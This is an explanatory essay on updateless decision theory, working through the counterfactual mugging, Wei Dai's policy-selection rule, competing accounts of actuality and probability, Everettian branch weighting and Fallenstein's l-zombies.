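# Updateless decision theory and the actual world: should finding yourself in one branch guide your choice?

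## The counterfactual mugging and the updateless rule

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should carry out the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when later observations seem to show that parts of the plan no longer matter. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Under more familiar theories, an agent first drops the possibilities that its observations exclude, then picks the best act for the world it finds itself in. The two approaches usually lead to the same act. In the small class of cases where they differ, the disagreement is about whether an agent should choose only for the world it experiences or also for worlds it no longer believes it lives in.

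The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the same forum. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, so Omega asks an agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent learns all of this after the toss and must decide whether to pay.

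Before the toss, someone who would pay after tails has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Someone who would refuse gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
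| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This example illustrates most of the debate's vocabulary. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, including how the coin lands. The *branches* are the different ways events can go within the story, here heads and tails. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before the observation, here 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Only one observation in the mugging calls for an act, so there are only two policies, paying and refusing. The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum of its values in each possible world, weighted by that world's probability (dollars stand in for value throughout). *Updating* means setting the probability of every world that conflicts with the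 observation to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. An agent that updates on tails raises the probability of the tails world from 0.5 to 1. A judgement made before the observation is *ex ante*, and one made after it but before the outcome is known is *ex interim*. Paying is worth $4,950 ex ante and −$100 ex interim.

Nesov built the case to rule out the ordinary reasons for paying. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would make paying $100 cheaper than refusing. This agent learns of the game too late for that. It will also never meet Omega again. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, argued for paying if the offer is repeated, since a payer improves its chances of getting the $10,000 in the next round. On the many-worlds interpretation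 of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world, so a payer might say that the money reaches a real counterpart who saw heads. Nesov therefore makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of those worlds.

Neither of the two main theories in academic philosophy supports paying. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should judge an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory (EDT) by what it is evidence for. They famously disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. EDT favours leaving the $1,000, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT favours taking the $1,000 as well, because the choice cannot change what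 the predictor has already done.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. The causal decision theorist refuses because handing over $100 cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, or cause Omega to pay out on tails. For the evidential decision theorist, paying would be good news if the coin were still hidden, since it would suggest that Omega had predicted payment and would give the agent $10,000 on heads. But the agent has seen tails, so its chance of receiving the $10,000 is zero whether it pays or not.

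MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two theories in a notation that makes the common element visible. With *U* for utility, *D* for the decision and *Obs* for the observation, the agent maximises:

- under EDT, E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs* = *o*]
- under CDT, E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs* = *o*]

The "do" means that the agent considers setting the act from outside, without treating the act as evidence about what caused it. This is the only difference between the formulas, and it doesn't affect the mugging. What matters there is that both theories condition on the observation, which makes them both *updateful*. Yet the forum's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that a follower of either theory, if asked before the toss, can see the value of agreeing to pay. Defenders of UDT have based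 an argument about commitment on that reversal.

### Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. It has access to its own source code, S, and a data string, X, containing all its memories and sensory inputs, and it must return an output string, Y. Dai then asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of something else.

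Dai first considers how the choice of output Y for input X affects computations. Any program that calls S, the agent's decision program, with input X will receive Y and continue from there. The choice also determines what happens in programs that contain different code, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls the effects on this second group logical consequences, and Omega's prediction is one of them. To predict whether the agent would pay after tails, Omega has to work out what S returns when X reports tails. The output of S therefore determines both what the agent does on the tails branch and what Omega predicts on the heads branch, without any signal having to pass between them.

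Dai also models the physical universe as a program that contains S. Since the agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, Dai gives it a list of programs it cares about (P1, P2, P3 and so on) and a utility function over the ways all of them might run. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" module. The proposal leaves open how this module would work.

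The agent never updates during this procedure. It can ignore any program on its list that never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on the answer in any other way. Its choice makes no difference to those programs, so it doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero. But the heads branch of the mugging stays in the calculation because it contains Omega's prediction of what S does after tails. The observation still matters because it identifies which of its possible choices the agent is now making. *UDT1.01* (2024), a later introduction to the theory, summarizes this with the slogan "Observations are for locating yourself".

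Dai models the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (Dai swaps the sides of the coin, but this report follows Nesov's version.) If the agent pays, it ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as Nesov's. Omega does not have to be infallible, because Dai requires only that a decision to pay make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. Since the branches have equal weight, a rise of more than one percentage point in the chance of receiving $10,000 after heads outweighs the loss of $100 after tails.

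The original rule had a flaw, which Dai repaired in February 2010. Under that rule, the agent looked for the best output for the input it had received, which can fail when the value of one output depends on what the agent would do with other inputs. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One reads the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each can press button A or button B, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that looks only for the best response to "1" cannot tell which button to press, because A is right only if the other copy presses B. An agent that compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs can see that "A on 1, B on 2" wins and choose it by a fixed tie-breaking method. Each copy then looks up its own part. The difficulty grows with the number of situations. Four situations with two possible acts in each give sixteen mappings, and a predictor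 could attach a different payoff to each.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets down both versions exactly. Let *E* stand for a complete record of how all the programs run, *U(E)* for its utility, and *M* for the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to it. In the first version, UDT1, an agent that receives input *X* scores each output *Y* by

EU_X(*Y*) = Σ_E *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

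and returns the output with the highest score. In the second, UDT1.1, it scores each input-output mapping *f* by

EU(*f*) = Σ_E *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

finds the best mapping *f\**, and returns *f\**(*X*). The input does not appear in the second score at all. An agent could do the entire calculation before receiving any data and afterwards merely consult the result.

The name "UDT" now covers a family of theories. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two attempts to formalize it. In one, the agent draws a diagram of the world that contains logical as well as causal links, sets the node for its own algorithm to each policy in turn, and calculates the expected utility. In the other, it goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a mathematical proof that some policy would bring the outcome about. They consider neither fully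 satisfactory, because nobody had a good account of what would follow if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output. They also name forerunners in academic philosophy, including David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing between whole policies, and Christopher Meacham, who proposed a similar procedure in 2010. MacDermott and colleagues treat updatelessness as a feature that can be added to an evidential theory, a causal theory, or a "functional" theory, which tracks logical links as Dai does. The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* presents its own theory as UDT applied to problems about observers and their copies.

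These differences matter for some puzzles but hardly at all for the mugging, where every updateless version recommends paying as long as Omega's prediction tracks the agent's policy. Here "UDT" means the second form of the rule, which is to carry out the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, whatever you have observed.

### Where the two rules agree

To state the contrast in terms of possible worlds, let *P(w)* be the prior probability of world *w*, and let *U(w, π)* be the value of that world if the agent has policy *π*.

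- **Updateless:** find the policy *π\** that maximises Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *π*). On observing *o*, do *π\**(*o*).
- **Updateful:** on observing *o*, do the act *a* that maximises Σ_w *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*, *a*).

Here *P(w | o)* is the updated probability, which is zero for every world that conflicts with *o*. The updateless agent evaluates policies instead of acts, and uses the prior instead of updated probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues observe that evaluating policies changes nothing unless the agent also uses the prior. An agent that updates on tails and then compares policies will score "pay after tails" at −$100 and refuse as before.

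For most decisions it makes no difference which rule an agent follows, and one can show why in a few lines. Suppose that the value of each world depends only on the act the agent performs on the observation it makes in that world. Suppose also that the agent's policy has no influence on how likely the various observations are. Then one can sort the worlds by observation and rewrite the expected utility of a policy as

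EU(*π*) = Σ_o *P*(*o*) · [ Σ_w *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*, *π*(*o*)) ]

Each bracket contains only the act that the policy assigns to that observation, so the updateless agent can maximise the total by choosing the best act for each bracket separately. The factor *P(o)* is a fixed positive number, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The updateful agent maximises the same bracket, so the two agents choose the same act, except possibly when there is a tie.

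The mugging violates the first supposition. Its heads bracket contains the agent's act after *tails*, because that act determines what Omega pays. Without this link, the disagreement would disappear. If Omega gave everyone $10,000 after heads, the policy of paying after tails would still be worth $4,950, but refusing would be worth $5,000, so an updateless agent would also keep its $100.

Everyday versions of the story can easily lose the link. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* described a lottery with two $100 tickets left and a prize of $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Many people would pay him, but another commenter noticed that nothing in the story implies Bob would have handed over a winning ticket only to someone who would have reimbursed him for a losing one. Without that condition, the reasons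 for paying are ordinary ones such as fairness and friendship, and an updateful agent can act on those too.

An updateless agent still learns from evidence. In Dai's second example, someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls, while the agent states the probability that the next is red. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards accuracy, the policy with the best average score starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after two, always giving the share of red among the balls that remain. Updating would produce the same numbers. The agent fixed its policy in advance, but the policy specifies a response to each piece of evidence. Soares and Fallenstein draw the general lesson that an agent that selects policies can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible.

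Branches can be linked without a being like Omega. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice holds a card that is either high or low, and she benefits if Bob believes it is low. When the card is low, she is tempted to show it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a card she hides is high. Hiding the low card leaves her worse off in that branch but protects her in the branch where the card is high. This link requires only an opponent who understands how she plays, so the structure is much less exotic than the mugging makes it seem.

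Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the agent's prior. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* to pay Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Under the updateless rule, an agent whose prior makes No-mega more likely than Omega should refuse to pay even when it meets Omega.

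One objector responded that an agent acting on a prior from before it knew which being it would meet is ignoring something it knows. If the agent may use the fact that it has met Omega, then presumably it may also use the fact that the coin came up tails, and in that case paying only loses money. A defender of UDT can reply that No-mega is so improbable that the choice of starting point hardly affects the answer. That is fair for this example, but it does not explain why an agent might use one of the two facts and not the other. Someone who wants to pay Omega therefore has to explain which prior to use, and this becomes harder when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

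The objection also raises a more basic question, which arises even if everyone agrees on the prior. Does seeing tails give the agent a reason to stop counting heads? The updateful answer is that it obviously does, because the agent is in the tails world, which is the actual one, and nobody receives $10,000 in a world that never came about. A defender of UDT might deny that the heads world is any less real, a reply that depends on what "actual" means. In 2009, Dai suggested taking as the default setting a multiverse in which every mathematical structure also exists physically, so that the heads branch exists as fully as the tails branch. Or the defender might grant that only the tails world is actual and hold that the agent should pay regardless.

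## What it means to call one world actual

Philosophers disagree about what makes a world the actual one. An agent who sees a coin land tails and says "heads did not happen" therefore commits to different things depending on which view is right, even though the sentence hardly seems to need analysis.

On the *absolute* account, which is close to common sense, exactly one possible world is real. The others are only ways things could have gone. People can describe them and give them probabilities, but nobody lives in them. "Actual" names a status that only the real world has, no matter who is speaking.

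The philosopher David Lewis defended an *indexical* account of actuality. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. If a caller in Oslo says "it's snowing here" and a caller in Lisbon says "it isn't snowing here", they don't disagree. Lewis held that "actual" works like "here" and picks out the speaker's own world. He combined this point about language with modal realism, the much bolder thesis that every possible world exists as concretely as ours and that no two worlds are connected in space, time or causation. On this combined view, every world is actual to its inhabitants, and no world is actual in any further sense.

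If the absolute account is right, "heads did not happen" means there is no heads outcome anywhere, so nobody received $10,000 or missed out on it. If Lewis is right, the sentence is still true, but only in the way that "it isn't snowing here" is true when said in Lisbon. In other worlds the coin landed heads, and people very like the agent can truthfully say that tails did not happen, some of whom have just received $10,000 from Omega.

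Lewis's view gives less support to paying, as UDT recommends, than one might expect. His worlds cover every possibility, so they already include heads worlds where Omega foresaw payment and handed over the money, and others where it foresaw refusal and kept it. Nothing the agent does adds or removes a world. Nor did Lewis think that other worlds should matter much to us. Critics objected that if every possible good and evil exists somewhere, there is no point in trying to do good. Lewis answered that what people ordinarily care about is what happens in their own world. A modal realist who shares that attitude can believe in the heads world and still keep the $100.

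### What the prior's numbers stand for

The updateless rule keeps using the prior after the coin has landed. The 0.5 on heads is easy to interpret before the toss but harder afterwards, because the agent then knows how the coin in front of it landed.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai thinks of probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four things the weights might be.

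| What the weights are | Which worlds are real | Dai's worries |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about which world is real | Only one | The choice of world seems arbitrary. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky. |
| Beliefs about which world one is in | All | Before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, yet the weights cannot all be equal. |
| Degrees of reality | All, but some more than others | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what decides it. |
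| Degrees of care | All | What one cares about also seems arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be. |

(The weights cannot all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds, because equal weights would then add up to zero or infinity instead of one.)

If the weights are beliefs of either kind, seeing tails reduces the weight on heads to zero. This holds whether only one world is real or all of them are and the agent is working out which is its own. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, a thesis that builds on Lewis's work, treats the content of a belief about which world is one's own as a "centred" proposition, one that is true or false of a particular individual at a particular time and not just of a whole world. "I am in a heads world" is a centred proposition, and an agent that has seen tails knows it is false. If the agent keeps using 0.5, that number no longer describes its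 beliefs, so it needs some other reason to use it.

The other two readings give a reason to leave the weights unchanged after an observation. If the weights are degrees of reality, or "reality fluid" as forum members sometimes put it, observation doesn't affect them, because finding yourself in one of two equally real worlds doesn't make the other less real. If the weights are degrees of care, an agent that sees tails learns which world it is in, but this need not change how much it cares about the other one (though some agents have values that do change with what they observe).

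Dai sees arbitrariness as the main problem for all four. The prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information. A popular candidate is the universal prior, which gives each world-history the probability that a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) would produce it if fed random bits. Histories that a short program can generate therefore get more weight. But there are many universal Turing machines, and complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer one. Matolcsi (2026) points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that on some convoluted machine, a very short program produces our laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Predictions based on different machines would converge given unlimited evidence, but people have to make decisions with limited evidence.

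Dai leaned towards the care reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best and because it suits UDT, which Dai thinks ordinary updating only approximates. The reading caught on, and *What does probability really mean* (2022) reports the impression that many people on the forum preferred it to reality fluid.

The obvious objection to treating probabilities as measures of how much we care about each world is that it makes them too easy to choose. A commenter on Dai's post asked why anyone who could pick their own weights would favour simple worlds, rather than put all the weight on worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied that people don't care only about those worlds, and that they don't adopt such a prior for the same reason they don't rewrite their utility function to give everything infinite utility. Dai also suggested asking whether you would put all your money into lottery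 tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If your behaviour would stay much the same, you probably already care more about simple worlds.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, took the care reading further. He believes that all mathematical structures exist and that none exists more than any other, so favouring simpler ones can only be a preference. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya 2014, the forum name of Benja Fallenstein) replied to this view. In the comments, kokotajlod objected that anyone can rescue any theory by appealing to what they care about. Suppose the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter can then say that infinitely many copies of them do live near such a teapot, and that they care most about those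 copies. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between this defence and the one based on simplicity.

In kokotajlod's next example, society is split over which measure of simplicity to use, and the two camps expect different results from an enormous particle collider. On the care reading they disagree only about ethics, so the experiment cannot settle the dispute. The side whose expectations fail will say that it apparently lives in a more complicated world than the ones it cares about most. Garrabrant replied that these subjective weights feel no more optional than the badness of killing, and that an objective measure would replace them if someone discovered one. This explains why Garrabrant is not tempted to change the weights, but not why the believer in the teapot should change theirs.

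For the mugging, the consequence is that the care reading permits paying without requiring it. An agent that divides its concern between the two worlds should pay if

*c*(heads) × $10,000 > *c*(tails) × $100,

which holds whenever heads gets more than 1/101, or about 1%, of the total. Very little concern for the heads world is enough. But an agent that gives it none can refuse without any inconsistency, and nothing in the care reading shows that it has made a mistake.

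The reading also helps clarify what an updateless agent believes. Matolcsi suggests thinking of probabilities as betting odds, preferably with a prize that is worth the same in all circumstances, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. Even this definition fails for some questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. The mugging raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent cares equally about both worlds and has seen tails. It is indifferent between the happy planet appearing in the heads world and in the tails world, so by this measure its probability for heads is still 0.5. But if someone offers it an ordinary bet on how the coin in front of it landed, it will back tails at any odds, since it can win or lose only in the tails world. The agent can therefore assign heads a probability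 of 0.5 in Matolcsi's sense and still correctly expect to see tails when it looks at the coin.

### Caring about quantum branches

The care reading has a respected counterpart in the philosophy of physics. The many-worlds, or Everett, interpretation puts each outcome of a measurement in its own quantum branch. Every branch has an amplitude, and standard quantum mechanics treats the square of the amplitude's size as the probability of the outcome. It is hard to see how this number can be a probability if every outcome is certain to occur.

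Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that it measures care. Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle, which will come out "up" in one branch and "down" in the other. According to Greaves she has nothing to be uncertain about, because she knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". But she still has to weigh their interests against each other, and Greaves argues that she should do so in proportion to squared amplitude. If *a*ᵢ is the amplitude of branch *i* and *V*ᵢ is the value of what happens to her successor there, she should maximise

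Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ|² · *V*ᵢ.

Suppose "up" has a squared amplitude of 0.8 and "down" has 0.2, and a bet would bring the first successor $10 and cost the second $30. The bet is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2, so she should take it. An ordinary gambler with an 80% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of losing $30 would do the same calculation.

The reason for caring about both successors comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the existence of future people connected to one's present self in the right way. An ordinary person has one such successor at a time, while Alice has two. David Wallace, another philosopher of physics, similarly holds that a branching agent should act for the benefit of its descendants for the same reason that other people act for their single descendant. Greaves doesn't think anyone has convincingly derived the squared-amplitude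 rule from weaker principles, and recommends accepting it as more or less basic.

Greaves also addresses a version of the collider problem, which is how evidence could support a theory on which everything happens. Alice will accept bets at odds that match her degrees of care. If she then revises her belief in quantum mechanics by any method other than standard updating, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that loses her money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument has no force against someone who regards the results as irrelevant and never revises the belief.

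The heads world differs from Alice's branches in ways that are inconvenient for UDT. On the Everett interpretation, both of Alice's branches exist as a consequence of a physical theory with strong evidence behind it. Nobody has comparable evidence that a heads world exists just because an ordinary coin could have landed heads. Physics also supplies the weights of quantum branches, whereas the weight of a merely possible result has to come from somewhere else.

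Greaves's argument is also about Alice *before* the measurement, when both successors are her future selves, whereas Omega approaches the agent in the mugging after the coin toss. By then, as Greaves notes, the Alice who saw "up" and the Alice who saw "down" are not each other's future selves. So even if Omega had used a quantum coin with equal amplitudes, the agent that saw tails would be giving up $100 to benefit something like a twin. It should do so if it cares about the twin at least 1% as much as about itself, but Parfit's argument about survival doesn't imply that it must.

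### Does UDT come with a metaphysics?

The post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* started a long argument on LessWrong about whether people who defend such verdicts rely on unstated claims about reality. The post's main target is functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares presented in a 2017 paper.

The example is blackmail. Omega knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to reveal it unless you pay $100. Making the threat has a small cost for Omega, which would not have bothered if it had predicted that you would refuse. Everyone can agree that it is good to become a person who refuses, since such people don't get threatened. But suppose you have never thought about the matter and the threat has already arrived. The author sees three broad ways to make sense of refusing at that point:

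- **Alternate realities.** Other branches exist, and by refusing here you prevent the blackmail there. According to the author, people usually talk about UDT this way.
- **Changing the past.** There is only one reality, but refusing makes it the case that the threat never came and that something else happened instead.
- **Platonism.** You might be an abstract object, namely the computation that is your decision process, and its output determines whether anyone gets blackmailed in the physical world.

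The author is sympathetic to these ideas, and the summary of the post's series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, promises an argument that the metaphysics is true. The author's complaint is that the metaphysics goes unstated, so two people can argue for a long time about whether refusing is "rational" when they really disagree about whether other realities exist. The author credits Soares with being more open, because he has granted that "you're metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, while "you turn down guaranteed money" would not.

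Not all of these options carry over to the mugging. Someone who refuses blackmail can say that refusing tends to prevent the threat, but the coin lands tails just as often for agents that pay as for agents that refuse. The remaining options are that the heads branch exists, or that the agent is partly a computation on which Omega's behaviour after heads depends.

A fourth option might be to care about the heads world without believing in it. The author dismisses this in a footnote as "just a formal trick", because people don't care about things that they don't, at gut level, believe to be real in some way.

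Garrabrant, at least, reports being an exception, and professes to hope that a simple set of mathematical laws would give rise to creatures with happy lives even if nobody ever ran them and no such creatures existed anywhere. The author could reply that Garrabrant must intuitively regard the creatures as real in some way. But if caring about something is enough to show that one thinks it real, a defender of UDT doesn't need to deny the footnote's claim. In a comment on the post, Dai agreed that the original UDT was open about its metaphysics, and quoted the 2009 passage to show it. As an alternative to the physical existence of all mathematical structures, that passage suggests that we might have direct preferences about them, in which case they need not exist physically.

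Other commenters denied that any special metaphysics was involved. One argued that a person can have normal views about what exists and an unusual view about what makes actions good, namely that they belong to the most successful strategy. The author asked in what sense refusing is successful for an AI that someone has created and immediately blackmailed, since refusing leaves that AI worse off. The commenter answered that the AI can use "real" for whatever determines what it expects to see, and still consider other possibilities when it chooses a strategy.

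Another commenter pointed out that every decision theory involves considering things that will not happen. In a deterministic world, a causal decision theorist compares several acts although only one of them is possible, and nobody concludes that the theorist believes the others will happen. Likewise, one can use probabilities without believing in a multiverse. In *Against possible worlds*, apeinthecoat102771 goes further and blames philosophers for taking talk of possible worlds literally when they could start from repeatable experiments such as coin tosses. The author accepted that this is a matter of degree, but saw a big difference between imagining an act you won't perform and supposing that your choice could make the situation you are in impossible.

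One commenter replied with an example from poker. A good player might roll a die to decide whether to fold or raise, because a player who always raised in that position would be easy to exploit. If the die comes up "fold", she folds, and she doesn't need to believe in other worlds where it came up "raise". The commenter asked why refusing blackmail should be any different. The author objected that poker players usually play many hands and have reputations to protect. The commenter then changed the example to a single game against an alien who will never meet another human, and predicted that game theorists would still say to follow the die. The author replied that game theorists who said this would be wrong, misled by how familiar poker is.

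The commenter's example is flawed, however, because it treats folding as the right move even when raising has the higher expected value, which cannot happen in an equilibrium. A player who sometimes folds and sometimes raises in the same position must expect to do equally well from both against her opponent's strategy, or she would drop the worse one. Obeying the die therefore doesn't lower her expected winnings, while paying Omega costs $100. The game with Alice's hidden card is a closer match, since hiding a low card leaves her worse off in that branch, but a game theorist who took Bob's beliefs as fixed would tell her to show it. So poker shows that one can follow a policy without believing in the worlds where it would have called for something else, but not that one should follow a policy at a loss.

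### Agents as algorithms

The Platonist option depends on the view that an agent is an algorithm rather than a physical object. In a remark that the post quotes, Garrabrant phrases this view as "I am an algorithm" and suggests that most decision theorists have never really considered it. An algorithm can run in many places, so if the agent is one, it is present wherever something computes its decision. It is then no longer obvious that the agent can act only in the tails world.

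In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni, who is sceptical of updatelessness, asks why so many people on the forum are confident of this. Dai replies that it seems to be the only way to make decisions well defined. An AI that knows its own source code S can ask what follows logically from "S outputs X". It could never know itself in complete detail as a physical system, so Dai doesn't see how to define the consequences of its choice in physical terms. Dai admits that the approach is somewhat suspect because it has trouble with humans, who don't know their own source code.

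DiGiovanni thinks "decision" may be a vague concept. A physical agent can ask what to expect if its brain goes through the process it calls deciding to do X, without knowing every detail of that process. The agent also doesn't have to be an algorithm to cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because evidential decision theory already recommends cooperating. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions people use to describe physical processes than that they are basic parts of reality.

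Another participant in the discussion argued that an infinite universe must contain exact copies of each of us, since matter can form a human body in only finitely many ways. DiGiovanni answered that a copy of a person is still not that person. An infinite universe also doesn't supply the copies that matter when decision theory appeals to algorithms, because nothing physically runs those copies. Fallenstein calls them l-zombies.

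Dai also mentioned the strong influence of physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure and that all such structures exist. One argument for it is that physics keeps replacing "stuff" with relations between more fundamental things, so eventually only relations will remain. DiGiovanni objects that explaining an atom as an arrangement of particles doesn't get rid of whatever the particles are made of. It doesn't follow that nothing is fundamental just because physics has shown that many things we took to be fundamental are not.

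These doubts fit a simpler view, on which there is one concrete world, beliefs are attempts to describe it, and forming beliefs is different from deciding what to care about. On this view, treating the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible world replaces a question about what is true with one about what the agent values. The probability of heads was a belief about the coin, and the agent now knows how the coin landed.

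### Whether the other worlds have to exist

The claim that UDT needs the other worlds to exist rests on an argument like this:

1. After seeing tails, an agent that follows UDT still gives weight to what happens in the heads world.
2. It makes sense to give weight to what happens in a world only if that world exists.
3. Therefore UDT makes sense only if the heads world exists.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is false as stated, because before the toss everyone gives weight to both worlds, including people who are sure that only one will be real. One can repair it by saying that a world should count only if it exists *or might exist for all the agent knows*. This allows for ordinary uncertainty and rules out the heads world once the agent has seen tails. But the repaired premise is more or less the updateful rule itself. A defender of UDT who thinks that acts are right when they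 belong to the best policy will reject it, and can do so without believing in any extra worlds.

The existence of the heads world would not be enough to justify paying. The agent's policy would also have to affect what happens there, and the agent would have to care about that effect. Lewis's worlds fail the first condition because they contain every outcome whatever the agent does. One commenter on the metaphysics post tried to avoid a similar problem by saying that a decision makes some possibilities exist more and others less, without changing what happens in any of them. That brings back degrees of reality, along with Dai's question of what determines them. The second condition can fail in the quantum version of the mugging, since the agent may not care what happens to its twin.

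If the heads world is real and Omega's payment there depends on the agent's policy, then paying makes someone $10,000 richer. If only the tails world is real, paying costs the agent $100 and benefits nobody except Omega. A defender of UDT who accepts the absolute account has to say that paying can still be rational in that case. Both sides also assume that an agent that sees tails must be in a tails world, which is less certain if Omega predicts people's choices by simulating them.

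## Whether experience shows which world is actual

The usual argument for updating starts from experience. An agent that has just seen a coin land tails might reason: "I am experiencing tails. Only minds that physically exist have experiences, so I physically exist. Nobody in a heads world is seeing what I see now, so my world must be a tails world. I should do what is best in a tails world, which is to keep my $100."

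Most people would accept all of this reasoning, except perhaps the last sentence. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein questioned the earlier steps too, and concluded that the reasoning is good enough for deciding what to believe but can go badly wrong when used to decide what to do.

### Minds that nobody runs

Fallenstein's argument uses the l-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie", a person who could have existed but never did. The name plays on the p-zombie, a creature from the philosophy of mind that has a normal human body and brain and behaves normally but isn't conscious. A complete program for an l-zombie would cover all their thoughts and surroundings. A computer running it would work through those thoughts, including "I am conscious, so I must exist". But nothing ever runs the program, so if experience requires a physical process, there is no experience. Fallenstein includes every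 program that someone could write in principle, even if nobody ever writes it.

Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies. If space is infinite, or if the many-worlds interpretation is right, then every physically possible human brain probably exists somewhere. But this isn't certain. An l-zombie would argue for its own existence in exactly the words a real person uses, so it's unclear how the real person can know from experience that they aren't making the same mistake.

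One response is to stop treating experience as evidence of existence. In a fairly small universe, you would then conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because only a tiny share of the possible human experiences ever occur. Fallenstein argues that you can't avoid this conclusion by pointing out that our universe apparently follows simple laws and that simple worlds are plausible candidates for being real. We don't know the exact laws, and some possible minds falsely remember seeing evidence for simple ones. Even if simple laws do hold, the only reason to think that they produce *you* is that you are here, which you have agreed not to use as evidence.

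Fallenstein found this conclusion unacceptable and proposed a way to avoid it. If real people and l-zombies both conclude that they exist, the l-zombies are wrong, but nobody experiences their thoughts, so the conclusion is correct whenever someone experiences it. Real people can therefore keep believing that they exist without any bad result.

This defence doesn't identify anything that a real person can detect and an l-zombie can't. It assesses a rule ("conclude that you exist") by how well things go if everyone follows it, much as UDT assesses policies. It also assumes that errors don't matter if nobody experiences them.

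Schwarz (2025) offers a more traditional defence in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your own brain, put it in a vat and switch it on, so that it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. Many philosophers would say that your evidence no longer favours being the ordinary person over being the brain in the vat, so you should be undecided. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person, because you were sure of it beforehand and have since learned nothing that you would have regarded as a reason for doubt.

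He adds that becoming undecided would cost you money. On Monday you would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday, thinking you might be a brain that someone switched on the day before, you would sell it back for $0.60, a loss of $0.30 that anyone could see in advance.

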